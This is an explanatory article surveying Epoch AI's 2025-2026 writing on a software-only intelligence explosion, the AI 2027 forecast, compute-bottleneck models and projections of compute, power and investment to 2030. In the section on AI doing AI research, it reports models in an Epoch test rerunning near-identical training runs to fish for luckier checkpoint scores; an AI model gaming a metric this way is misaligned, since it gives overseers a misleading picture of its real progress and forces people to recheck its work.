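# Epoch AI's 2025 writing on intelligence explosions, AI in 2030 and compute scaling

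## Epoch AI, AI 2027 and the question in dispute

Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that gathers data on artificial intelligence and forecasts its progress. In 2025 several of its writers wrote about the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress keeps getting faster. They mostly doubted that better software alone could cause one, because research also needs computing power and data. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a separate group of forecasters, thought it could. *AI 2027*, which they published in April 2025, describes a future in which AI goes from replacing programmers to outdoing people at every mental task in about nine months.

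### Epoch AI and its writers

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). In early 2025 the institute left its fiscal sponsor and became an independent non-profit with its own board. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists 21 full-time staff and spending of $5 million for the year. The money comes from donors and paying clients, including AI companies. OpenAI commissioned a set of research-level mathematics problems, xAI paid for an evaluation of one of its models, and Google DeepMind paid for several projects, including the long report "AI in 2030".

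In 2025 Epoch published 40 issues of its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, along with 38 short data notes and 14 reports and papers. Epoch says on the newsletter's index page that the posts give their authors' views, which the institute as a whole does not necessarily endorse, and contrasts them with its formal reports and papers. Most of the sceptical writing about an intelligence explosion appeared in the newsletter, so it is more accurate to attribute it to particular people than to Epoch.

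Two of those people are Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The essay appears in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), which ranks pieces by page views. Anson Ho, who works at Epoch, and Parker Whitfill were less committed to an answer. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they judged the data and assumptions in the debate shakier than most people realise. Guest author Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab who was also an AI governance intern at Google DeepMind, replied to AI 2027 directly in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025).

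Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is a formal report, which Owen (2025) introduced on Epoch's website on 16 September in *What will AI look like in 2030?* According to a notice on its cover, Google DeepMind commissioned the report and the conclusions are the authors' own. The report's subject is whether AI investment keeps growing. Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in that, which readers can reasonably keep in mind when checking the projections against events.

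Erdil and Barnett have a more direct interest. On 17 April 2025 they and Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do ordinary jobs. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) gave their goal as the full automation of the economy and sized the market by the roughly $18 trillion that American workers earn each year. Barnett had left Epoch by then, while Besiroglu and Erdil meant to stay "for another month or so", as Dyos reported. In June Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) described all three as Epoch alumni. The company was founded on the view that most of AI's value lies in ordinary labour, which is also the essay's thesis. Erdil and Barnett therefore have a stake in the thesis being right, although people who already believed it would have had good reason to start such a company.

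Not everyone connected with Epoch agrees with them, either. Josephson names Tom Davidson, who sits on Epoch's board, as a critic of the view that algorithmic progress depends on very large experiments.

### What the computing terms mean

In AI research, "compute" means computing power. Researchers count it in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

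Inference compute is the computing power a company uses to run a trained model, whether the model is answering customers or writing code for the company's own engineers. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas through trial runs and comparisons between methods. Many of these tests lead nowhere and outsiders rarely see them, but they are expensive. Using press reports, Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or inference.

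Chips vary in speed, so forecasters count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2024. A company with a million H100-equivalents may own far fewer than a million chips if its chips are newer and faster.

All of that is hardware. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises when researchers find better algorithms or training data. Epoch AI estimates that it roughly triples each year. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train one year would take about 10²⁵ the next, on the same chips.

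### The feedback loop

A software-only intelligence explosion is self-reinforcing progress in software efficiency while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. (Erdil and Barnett say "software-only singularity" for the same thing.) The loop runs like this:

1. A company trains an AI system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher.
2. It runs many copies of the system on chips it already has.
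3. The copies look for better algorithms and data, and software efficiency rises.
4. The same chips can now run more copies, or cleverer ones.
5. This larger or cleverer workforce goes back to step 3 and looks for the next improvement.

Those steps don't guarantee an explosion. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each round needs more work than the last. The rounds get shorter and progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, but if it grows more slowly, the rounds get longer, even though the loop still helps.

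The need for experiments is the other possible limit, and the one Epoch's writers cared about most. Erdil and Barnett think it more plausible that research takes both thinking and data, and AI researchers get their data by running experiments on chips. Suppose a company goes from ten thousand researchers to a million without buying hardware. Each researcher then has a hundredth of the machine time. They can think harder about which experiments to run, but at some point they are all waiting for machine time, and the company has to obtain more chips. Erdil and Barnett allow that AI could speed up chip production too, but only after spreading through the semiconductor supply chain and probably much of the wider economy, so the explosion would no longer depend on software alone.

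Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* offers a decent reply, arguing that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. A fixed stock of chips could then run more experiments each year. How far that helps depends on the kind of experiment. If a small test can show that an idea works, reducing the compute needed per test is nearly as good as adding chips. Josephson argues, however, that the most valuable ideas have tended to need a lot of compute before anyone could see that they worked.

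### AI 2027 as its authors told it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in sections that cover shorter periods as it proceeds, down to single months by 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race between companies and countries continues and one in which the race slows down.

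AI 2027 tracks OpenBrain's pace with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that one week of work on algorithms with AI help achieves what five weeks would without it. The multiplier accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments but excludes growth in training compute, which AI 2027 credits with about half of current progress. It measures relative speed, so a huge multiplier need not last. In AI 2027's example, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year under human researchers. With a multiplier of 100, it halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress plateaus.

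In AI 2027, the multiplier on OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, relative to progress without AI, is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027. In March, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human and runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. But the multiplier rises only to 4, because coding is just one part of research.

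*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the later milestones. It takes the March 2027 coder as given and assumes no growth in training compute afterwards, so it forecasts a software-driven intelligence explosion.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story (race ending) | Median forecast | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
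| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole of the best human researcher's job | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 |

(The forecast gives the coder a multiplier of 5 where the story has 4.)

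To get the dates, they first guessed how long human researchers would need for each step without AI help and with a fixed supply of hardware, then ran a simulation in which the multiplier rises along the way. They allowed four human years to get from coder to researcher, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Four years of work takes about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and two months at 25, and their median was around four months. They put the next step at 19 human years and the last at 95, which the simulation compressed into about two months. The 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million.

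These multipliers take compute into account. For the coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that writing code would become about a hundred times faster, then estimated how much that would help a team that still had to wait for its experiments. The team could use all its chips on the most urgent project, run smaller tests and catch bugs before they wasted a run. They multiplied their guesses for such savings to get 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

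The 25 for the superhuman researcher rests largely on two small surveys and adjustments to their results. If every employee worked thirty times faster on the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. Six AI safety researchers had answered an informal Slack poll about working with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, guessing that researchers at leading companies depend more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then took off about half because copies of one AI share its blind spots, which gave 26. A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave 24 after other adjustments.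 A third method gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high.

The forecast depends heavily on how much a shortage of compute slows researchers down, and the estimate of that slowdown is based on evidence from a handful of people plus the authors' adjustments. In a December 2025 disclaimer, they wrote that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

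The title also misled some readers about the dates. In November 2025, the authors added a note to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) and that their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, but in 2026 they moved back towards shorter timelines.

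### Where the two sides part

Epoch AI and the AI 2027 group share some of their evidence. Epoch AI lists the AI 2027 takeoff forecast among the notable works that cite its research, and Lifland told the institute that his group used its index of AI capabilities to estimate the recent rate of software progress. The two groups disagree about how much research a vastly larger and cleverer workforce could do on the same chips.

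Under a post at Interconnects, an AI newsletter, a commenter who thinks a software-only explosion is likely pointed out that AI 2027's largest multipliers come from AIs that beat humans at all of AI research, including choosing what to try. AI 2027 attributes only the first fivefold speedup to faster coding, which the commenter would have put at threefold. The newsletter's author answered that "the multiples in research speed are from compute not ability". If that is right, superhuman researchers with a fixed stock of chips would speed up research less than expected.

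Owen's report lists substantial automation of research among the things that could divert AI from its present trend, but in the summary Owen sees no particular reason to expect algorithmic progress to speed up. Other writers at Epoch asked how long full automation would take, in an essay included in Epoch AI's spring round-up, or whether training compute could keep growing at all, in two essays that Epoch AI (2025) listed that September.

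The main pieces, in order:

- **Early 2025**, Erdil and Barnett, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*: will AI change the economy mainly by doing research or by doing ordinary work?
- **Spring 2025**, Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines: why might full automation take decades?
- **16 May 2025**, Josephson, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*: do the best algorithms prove themselves in small experiments, or only at large scale?
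- **Late summer 2025**, two newsletter essays on compute scaling: why did GPT-5 use less training compute than GPT-4.5, and could long lead times slow the growth of compute?
- **16 September 2025**, Owen, *AI in 2030*: what happens if present trends in compute and investment last until 2030?
- **Late 2025**, Ho and Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*: how much would a million superhuman AI researchers speed up progress, and how could anyone find out?

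## Models and experiments on a software-only intelligence explosion

Whether the feedback loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research (r), economists' term for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Ho and Whitfill use the Jones model, which economists first wrote to relate research to productivity across a whole economy. Let A be software efficiency and F be research input, meaning people, AI systems and experiments together. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

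growth rate of A = F^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra input speeds up research, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, and r is λ divided by β.

If AI does all the research, and research input is the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, then doubling A doubles that number. F is therefore proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, more time if r is below 1, and the same time if r is exactly 1.

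If r is only slightly above 1, growth accelerates slowly at first. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If the first took six months, the eleventh would take about six weeks, but it would begin only after nearly three years. If λ were 0.8 instead, the eleventh would take two years.

### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research input with the growth of software efficiency. They first measured input by counting the papers published each year. Their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was large, and the estimates ranged from below 1 to above it.

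Paper counts are a poor measure of a field where much of the work is training models. Their second estimate therefore used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the software efficiency of language models in general roughly tripled. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85 for staff (gL), 1.3 for compute (gK) and 1.1 for efficiency (gA). Ho and Whitfill also needed e, the share of research input that comes from compute, and took it from research budgets. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. A more careful count gave about 75%, and they used 67%, the average:

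r = gA / (e × gK + (1 − e) × gL) = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is close to the threshold of 1, but it describes a period when compute was growing quickly. In a software-only explosion, the chips are fixed and only the workforce grows. Ho and Whitfill's baseline for this case is the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. Under this formula, extra researchers always help, but labour's share of the input is only one third. This reduces r to about 0.32, and the same adjustment also brings the estimates based on paper counts below 1.

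The size of the cut depends on e. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess 40% speed on a tenth of the compute, which in the same formula implies an e of about 0.4 and an r of 0.64 with compute fixed. Their unadjusted poll figure of 60% implies an r of about 0.9. The OpenAI-based estimate would pass 1 only if compute's share were below about 16%.

Ho and Whitfill don't place much trust in these numbers. Language models borrow ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that came from computer vision, and OpenAI builds on academic work. Neither measure of input captures all of that. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r. On the output side they had only an average growth rate, and they assumed that software had improved steadily. That assumption now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on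 three of four capability measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. (Those measures include gains from extra compute, so they don't give the growth of software efficiency directly.)

Ho and Whitfill also have doubts about the model. Economists built it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but an explosion would involve growth of several orders of magnitude. The model has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a huge workforce would make huge progress almost at once, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It also treats making AI smarter as equivalent to running more copies of it. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak early language model, would arguably have little impact on the world. Nobody has good data on how much research a smarter workforce gets done.

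### How far thinking can replace compute

In a March 2025 Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett made a stronger version of the compute argument. They put the odds of a software-only explosion at about even if researchers' effort is the only input, but thought it unlikely if experiments are a second input that effort cannot easily replace. Software has improved fastest in AI, where experimental compute has also grown fastest, and they took this as a sign that experiments matter. They also noted that programmers had been automating parts of their work for years without any dramatic acceleration in science.

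They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research. As an example, they used 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They wrote that with an elasticity that low, an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

The standard formula for two inputs with a constant elasticity, giving labour (L) and compute (K) equal weight, is:

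F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

An elasticity of 0.7 makes ρ about −0.43. If today's labour and compute are both set to 1 and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and research input approaches 2^(1/0.43), or about 5. So an unlimited number of AI researchers on today's chips would supply only about five times today's research input. In his reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson says he thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, the limit is 32 times today's research input.

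| Workforce, with compute fixed | Research input at elasticity 0.7 | At elasticity 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | At elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times today's | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | No limit |

The elasticity matters little for a tenfold workforce and a great deal for a thousandfold one.

These limits apply to the pace of research, and progress at a limited pace can still add up to a large total. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the formula covers a single period. Algorithmic improvements accumulate and can make the same chips more productive later. If ideas got no harder to find, software efficiency at five times today's pace would triple five times in one year, a 243-fold gain. But ideas do get harder to find. In the Jones model, with r near 1 and research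 input held at five times today's level, progress slows to its present speed once efficiency has risen about fivefold, and it keeps slowing after that. This might be how Erdil and Barnett arrived at less than a tenfold improvement, a figure whose origin Davidson couldn't determine.

Davidson gives several reasons why factories may be a poor guide. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, so applying it to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might do that in days or weeks. The factory data also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that making every researcher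 as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold. That is a larger speedup than the manufacturing figure allows even for an unlimited workforce.

A commenter on Davidson's post raised a problem with the formula. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and the labour by three or four. With an elasticity well below 1, labour should by now be so scarce that more chips hardly help, yet companies still spend heavily on both. Davidson agreed that this counts against the simple model. The objection is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because the number of those has changed much less.

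Forethought, which published Davidson's earlier work on the subject, also keeps compute fixed in its simulations. In its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, full automation of AI research initially speeds up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress then happens in less than one year. Because it attributes half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress from software alone would require about six years of software progress at the ordinary rate. Davidson's own estimate of 10–40% is for a much larger gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year.

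### Whether small experiments are enough

Whether Ho and Whitfill's cut to one-third is right depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be. If small ones are enough, Forethought's point about experiments needing less compute holds, so both inputs grow as efficiency rises and r needs little or no cut. If experiments must be near the size of the largest training runs, a fixed supply of chips constrains research. Davidson doubts that researchers need such large experiments, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

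Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried two ways of measuring how easily labour replaces compute in AI research. They found that the two inputs were substitutes when they counted all research compute, but strong complements when they allowed for the need to experiment near frontier scale. Researchers can't settle the question with these data until someone establishes which approach is right.

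Josephson's guest post of May 2025 reports a study with four colleagues that divided algorithmic advances into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full model's size. For each one, they estimated how much extra compute the model would need to predict text equally well without it. Three methods that work at every scale (layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson attributes savings of 10 to 50 times or more, and perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, to advances that need scale.

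The larger figure comes from the research literature. The experiment could not have confirmed it, because the team tested at a single small size and so could not see a method's benefit grow with scale. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances they found were the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its derivatives, so the conclusion depends heavily on one invention. They also left out the later stages of training, where developers use reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into a reasoning model. Josephson notes that research on those stages often uses smaller models and many experiments, so it may need less compute per idea.

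Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small tests. Josephson partly agreed but argued that a "small" test at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to give early signs of an idea that needs scale. This weakens the bottleneck argument somewhat, since a company with a million H100-equivalents could run thousands of such tests at once.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

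Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment. The first would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. The second would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discovered. The third would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The benchmark in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the closest to the budget experiment, but it gave every researcher the same budget and measured how well each used it.

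An AI model or a human expert designed experiments for eight research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best human's score 2.3 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. That ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

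By this measure, better judgement works like extra hardware. In the manufacturing example, research input can't exceed five times its present level. If AI researchers get 2.3 times as much from each hour of experiments, that limit rises to more than eleven times the present level. The simple formula omits this effect. However, Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks were easy to score. When the two researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the models' advantage roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

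They also checked 540 of the models' official submissions for new ideas and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the test shows little about whether the models or the experts are more inventive. In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) similarly distinguish shallow from deep improvements, using the example of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People contributed deep improvements such as Muon, a training method that cut the time by 21%. Contributors had credited AI systems with help on four recent improvements.

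In Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each. Sol reached 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People therefore had to check all of the models' work, which made their help less valuable. The test covered only one paper, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

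Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' authors grade the output. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short on the research itself. The team explains why that matters with Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes half the work a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about twice as fast.

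Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as watching training runs for faults, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). The ratings are the writers' own judgements. AI still seems weak at choosing what research to do. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

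The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR describes as most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

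In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett could point to years of automated programming with no dramatic acceleration. That evidence was much weaker by late 2026. A doubling is still well below even the fivefold limit, though, and Anthropic's stock of chips wasn't fixed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

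The parameter r was meant to measure whether algorithmic progress compounds, and Whitfill has since returned to that question with Cunningham and others. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, Whitfill's group calculated that algorithmic progress can sustain itself only if research effort rises by about 15% for each point that AI gains on Epoch's capabilities index. The group estimated the actual rise at about 9%, without counting better choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added that effect and found that progress would sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of research spending. In 2024, research compute was 59% of OpenAI's combined spending on salaries and research compute.

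## AI in 2030: projections of compute, investment and capabilities

If a shortage of compute limits AI research, the pace of progress depends on how quickly companies can add more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast how compute would grow and what AI would be able to do as a result. By late 2026, these forecasts could be checked against a little over a year of evidence.

### How Epoch made the forecasts

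Epoch began with the inputs to AI: compute, money, data, chips and power. It measured how fast each had been growing, assumed that the growth would continue, and then looked for reasons why it might not. Anyone who extended the trend in training compute this way in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

To forecast capabilities, Epoch AI used benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI. It picked some that resembled real research work and kept only the scores of models that were probably the best available when released. It rescaled the scores so that 0 was the score expected from guessing and 1 was a perfect score, then fitted an S-shaped curve to them over time. The forecast is the date when the curve nears the top.

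The curve does not include training compute. Epoch expects scores to keep rising because compute is growing, but halving its compute projections would not change the projected dates. Either set of projections could therefore be wrong while the other is right.

Extrapolation only works on tasks where AI has already started to improve, which is the main reason Epoch gave no date for artificial general intelligence. Some of the hardest tasks had no good benchmark. On others, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help, AI had made so little progress that there was no trend to extrapolate. Nobody also knew how much compute general intelligence would need, or whether it would take new algorithms that might not arrive by 2030. Epoch described its forecasts as a minimum, covering tasks where AI was already improving.

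### Compute, cost and power

Training compute had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Epoch projected that this growth would continue and that the largest models of 2030 would be trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025. Fourfold annual growth over five years would be enough to reach that level (4⁵ = 1,024). Such a training run would use about 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and the largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to finish it.

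The world's stock of AI chips was growing more slowly, at 2.3-fold a year. The largest training runs could still grow faster because each used only about 2.5% of the world's chips at a time, but they can't increase their share indefinitely. If the stock keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, a run's share would reach 40% after five years of fourfold annual growth and would exceed 100% with fivefold growth.

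Longer training runs would ease the problem, because a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips for the same compute. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI warns that runs may stop getting longer, slowing overall growth after 2027. A company that trains one model for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms.

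Epoch AI estimates in its summary that a cluster for the largest runs of 2030 would cost over $100 billion, but in the full report it gives a figure of $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP. Both figures cover the whole cluster, which a company would use for many models. Epoch expected each model to cost billions of dollars.

The power needed for the largest training runs had been growing 2.1 times a year, and at that rate it would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, which only the largest power plants can produce. Compute grows faster than power because runs have been getting longer and chips more efficient. Epoch was less confident about this projection because it thought runs above a few gigawatts might prove too hard to organise by 2030. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so ten gigawatts would cost about $380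 billion at 2026 prices.

The report gives two figures for AI's share of the world's electricity in 2030, 1.2% and 2.4%. The lower figure corresponds to growth of about 1.6 times a year. For the higher one, Epoch assumed that AI used 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and that this would double every year, reaching 640 in 2030. That seems to be a mistake, because 640 is six doublings and 2030 is seven years after 2023. Seven doublings give 1,280 terawatt-hours, or nearly 5% of demand.

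Both figures already look too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Even 20 gigawatts, drawn all year, comes to 175 terawatt-hours, while doubling every year from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 would have given only 80 by 2026.

The other inputs have also mostly grown faster than Epoch projected. The later figures in this table come from the data-centre page and from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated on 5 November 2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

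| Input | Yearly growth projected in 2025 | Yearly growth in the later data | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest models | 4–5 times | 5 times since 2020, with few data after early 2025 | Unclear |
| Cost of training | 2–3 times | 3.5 times | Ahead |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power | 2.3 times | About 3 times in 2025 | Ahead |
| Power | 2.1 times, for the largest training runs | 2.3 times, for the largest single data centre | Slightly ahead |

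The projection for training compute is the most important and the hardest to check, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is in line with Epoch's path to 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which starts from about 10²⁶ in 2025 and reaches 4–5 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Grok 4 reached the 2026 level a year early, and compute would have to grow only about threefold a year from there to reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

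The path requires a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, and the hardware for that exists. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Using 40% of its capacity, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two months. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has done a run of that size.

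### What might have stopped the growth

In 2025, people used "hitting a wall" to mean several different things about AI. Epoch found little public evidence that scaling laws, the regular relationship between training compute and how well a model predicts text, had stopped working. Larger models were also doing about as well on tests as their size implied. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the usual gain was 14% for each tenfold increase in compute. But Epoch accepted that scaling was becoming harder in practice because of the money, power and chips it required.

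Progress since then supports Epoch's answer, with one qualification. The best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But those models have improved much faster than others, so a good part of the gain comes from a new way of using compute, not just from larger versions of the old models.

Data looked like a more definite limit. People have written about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, and Epoch thought developers might use it all before 2030, perhaps before 2027. It suggested that images, video and audio might increase the supply tenfold or more, if training on them proved useful enough, and that models could also write their own training data, especially where a computer can check the answers. Epoch cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning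 model on trillions of tokens that the model had generated from tens of millions of tokens of human data.

Epoch was unsure how much synthetic data would help, since a model may not be able to generate examples of skills it lacks. AI has since made some of its most striking advances in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. These advances are encouraging for synthetic data, but they are weaker evidence that it will work in subjects like biology, where checking an answer can take months in a laboratory.

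Epoch thought power was unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028, because companies could build solar farms with batteries or gas generators that don't need a grid connection, and could spread one training run over several sites. Companies have kept up so far. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028. Still, the largest sites of 2026 were only approaching one gigawatt, so a 10-gigawatt run would need about ten such sites.

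Investors could also decide that AI costs too much. Epoch replied that the spending would pay for itself if AI companies' revenue kept tripling each year, and that companies had already planned clusters up to 2028. Capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion.

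In June 2026 Epoch calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from outside.

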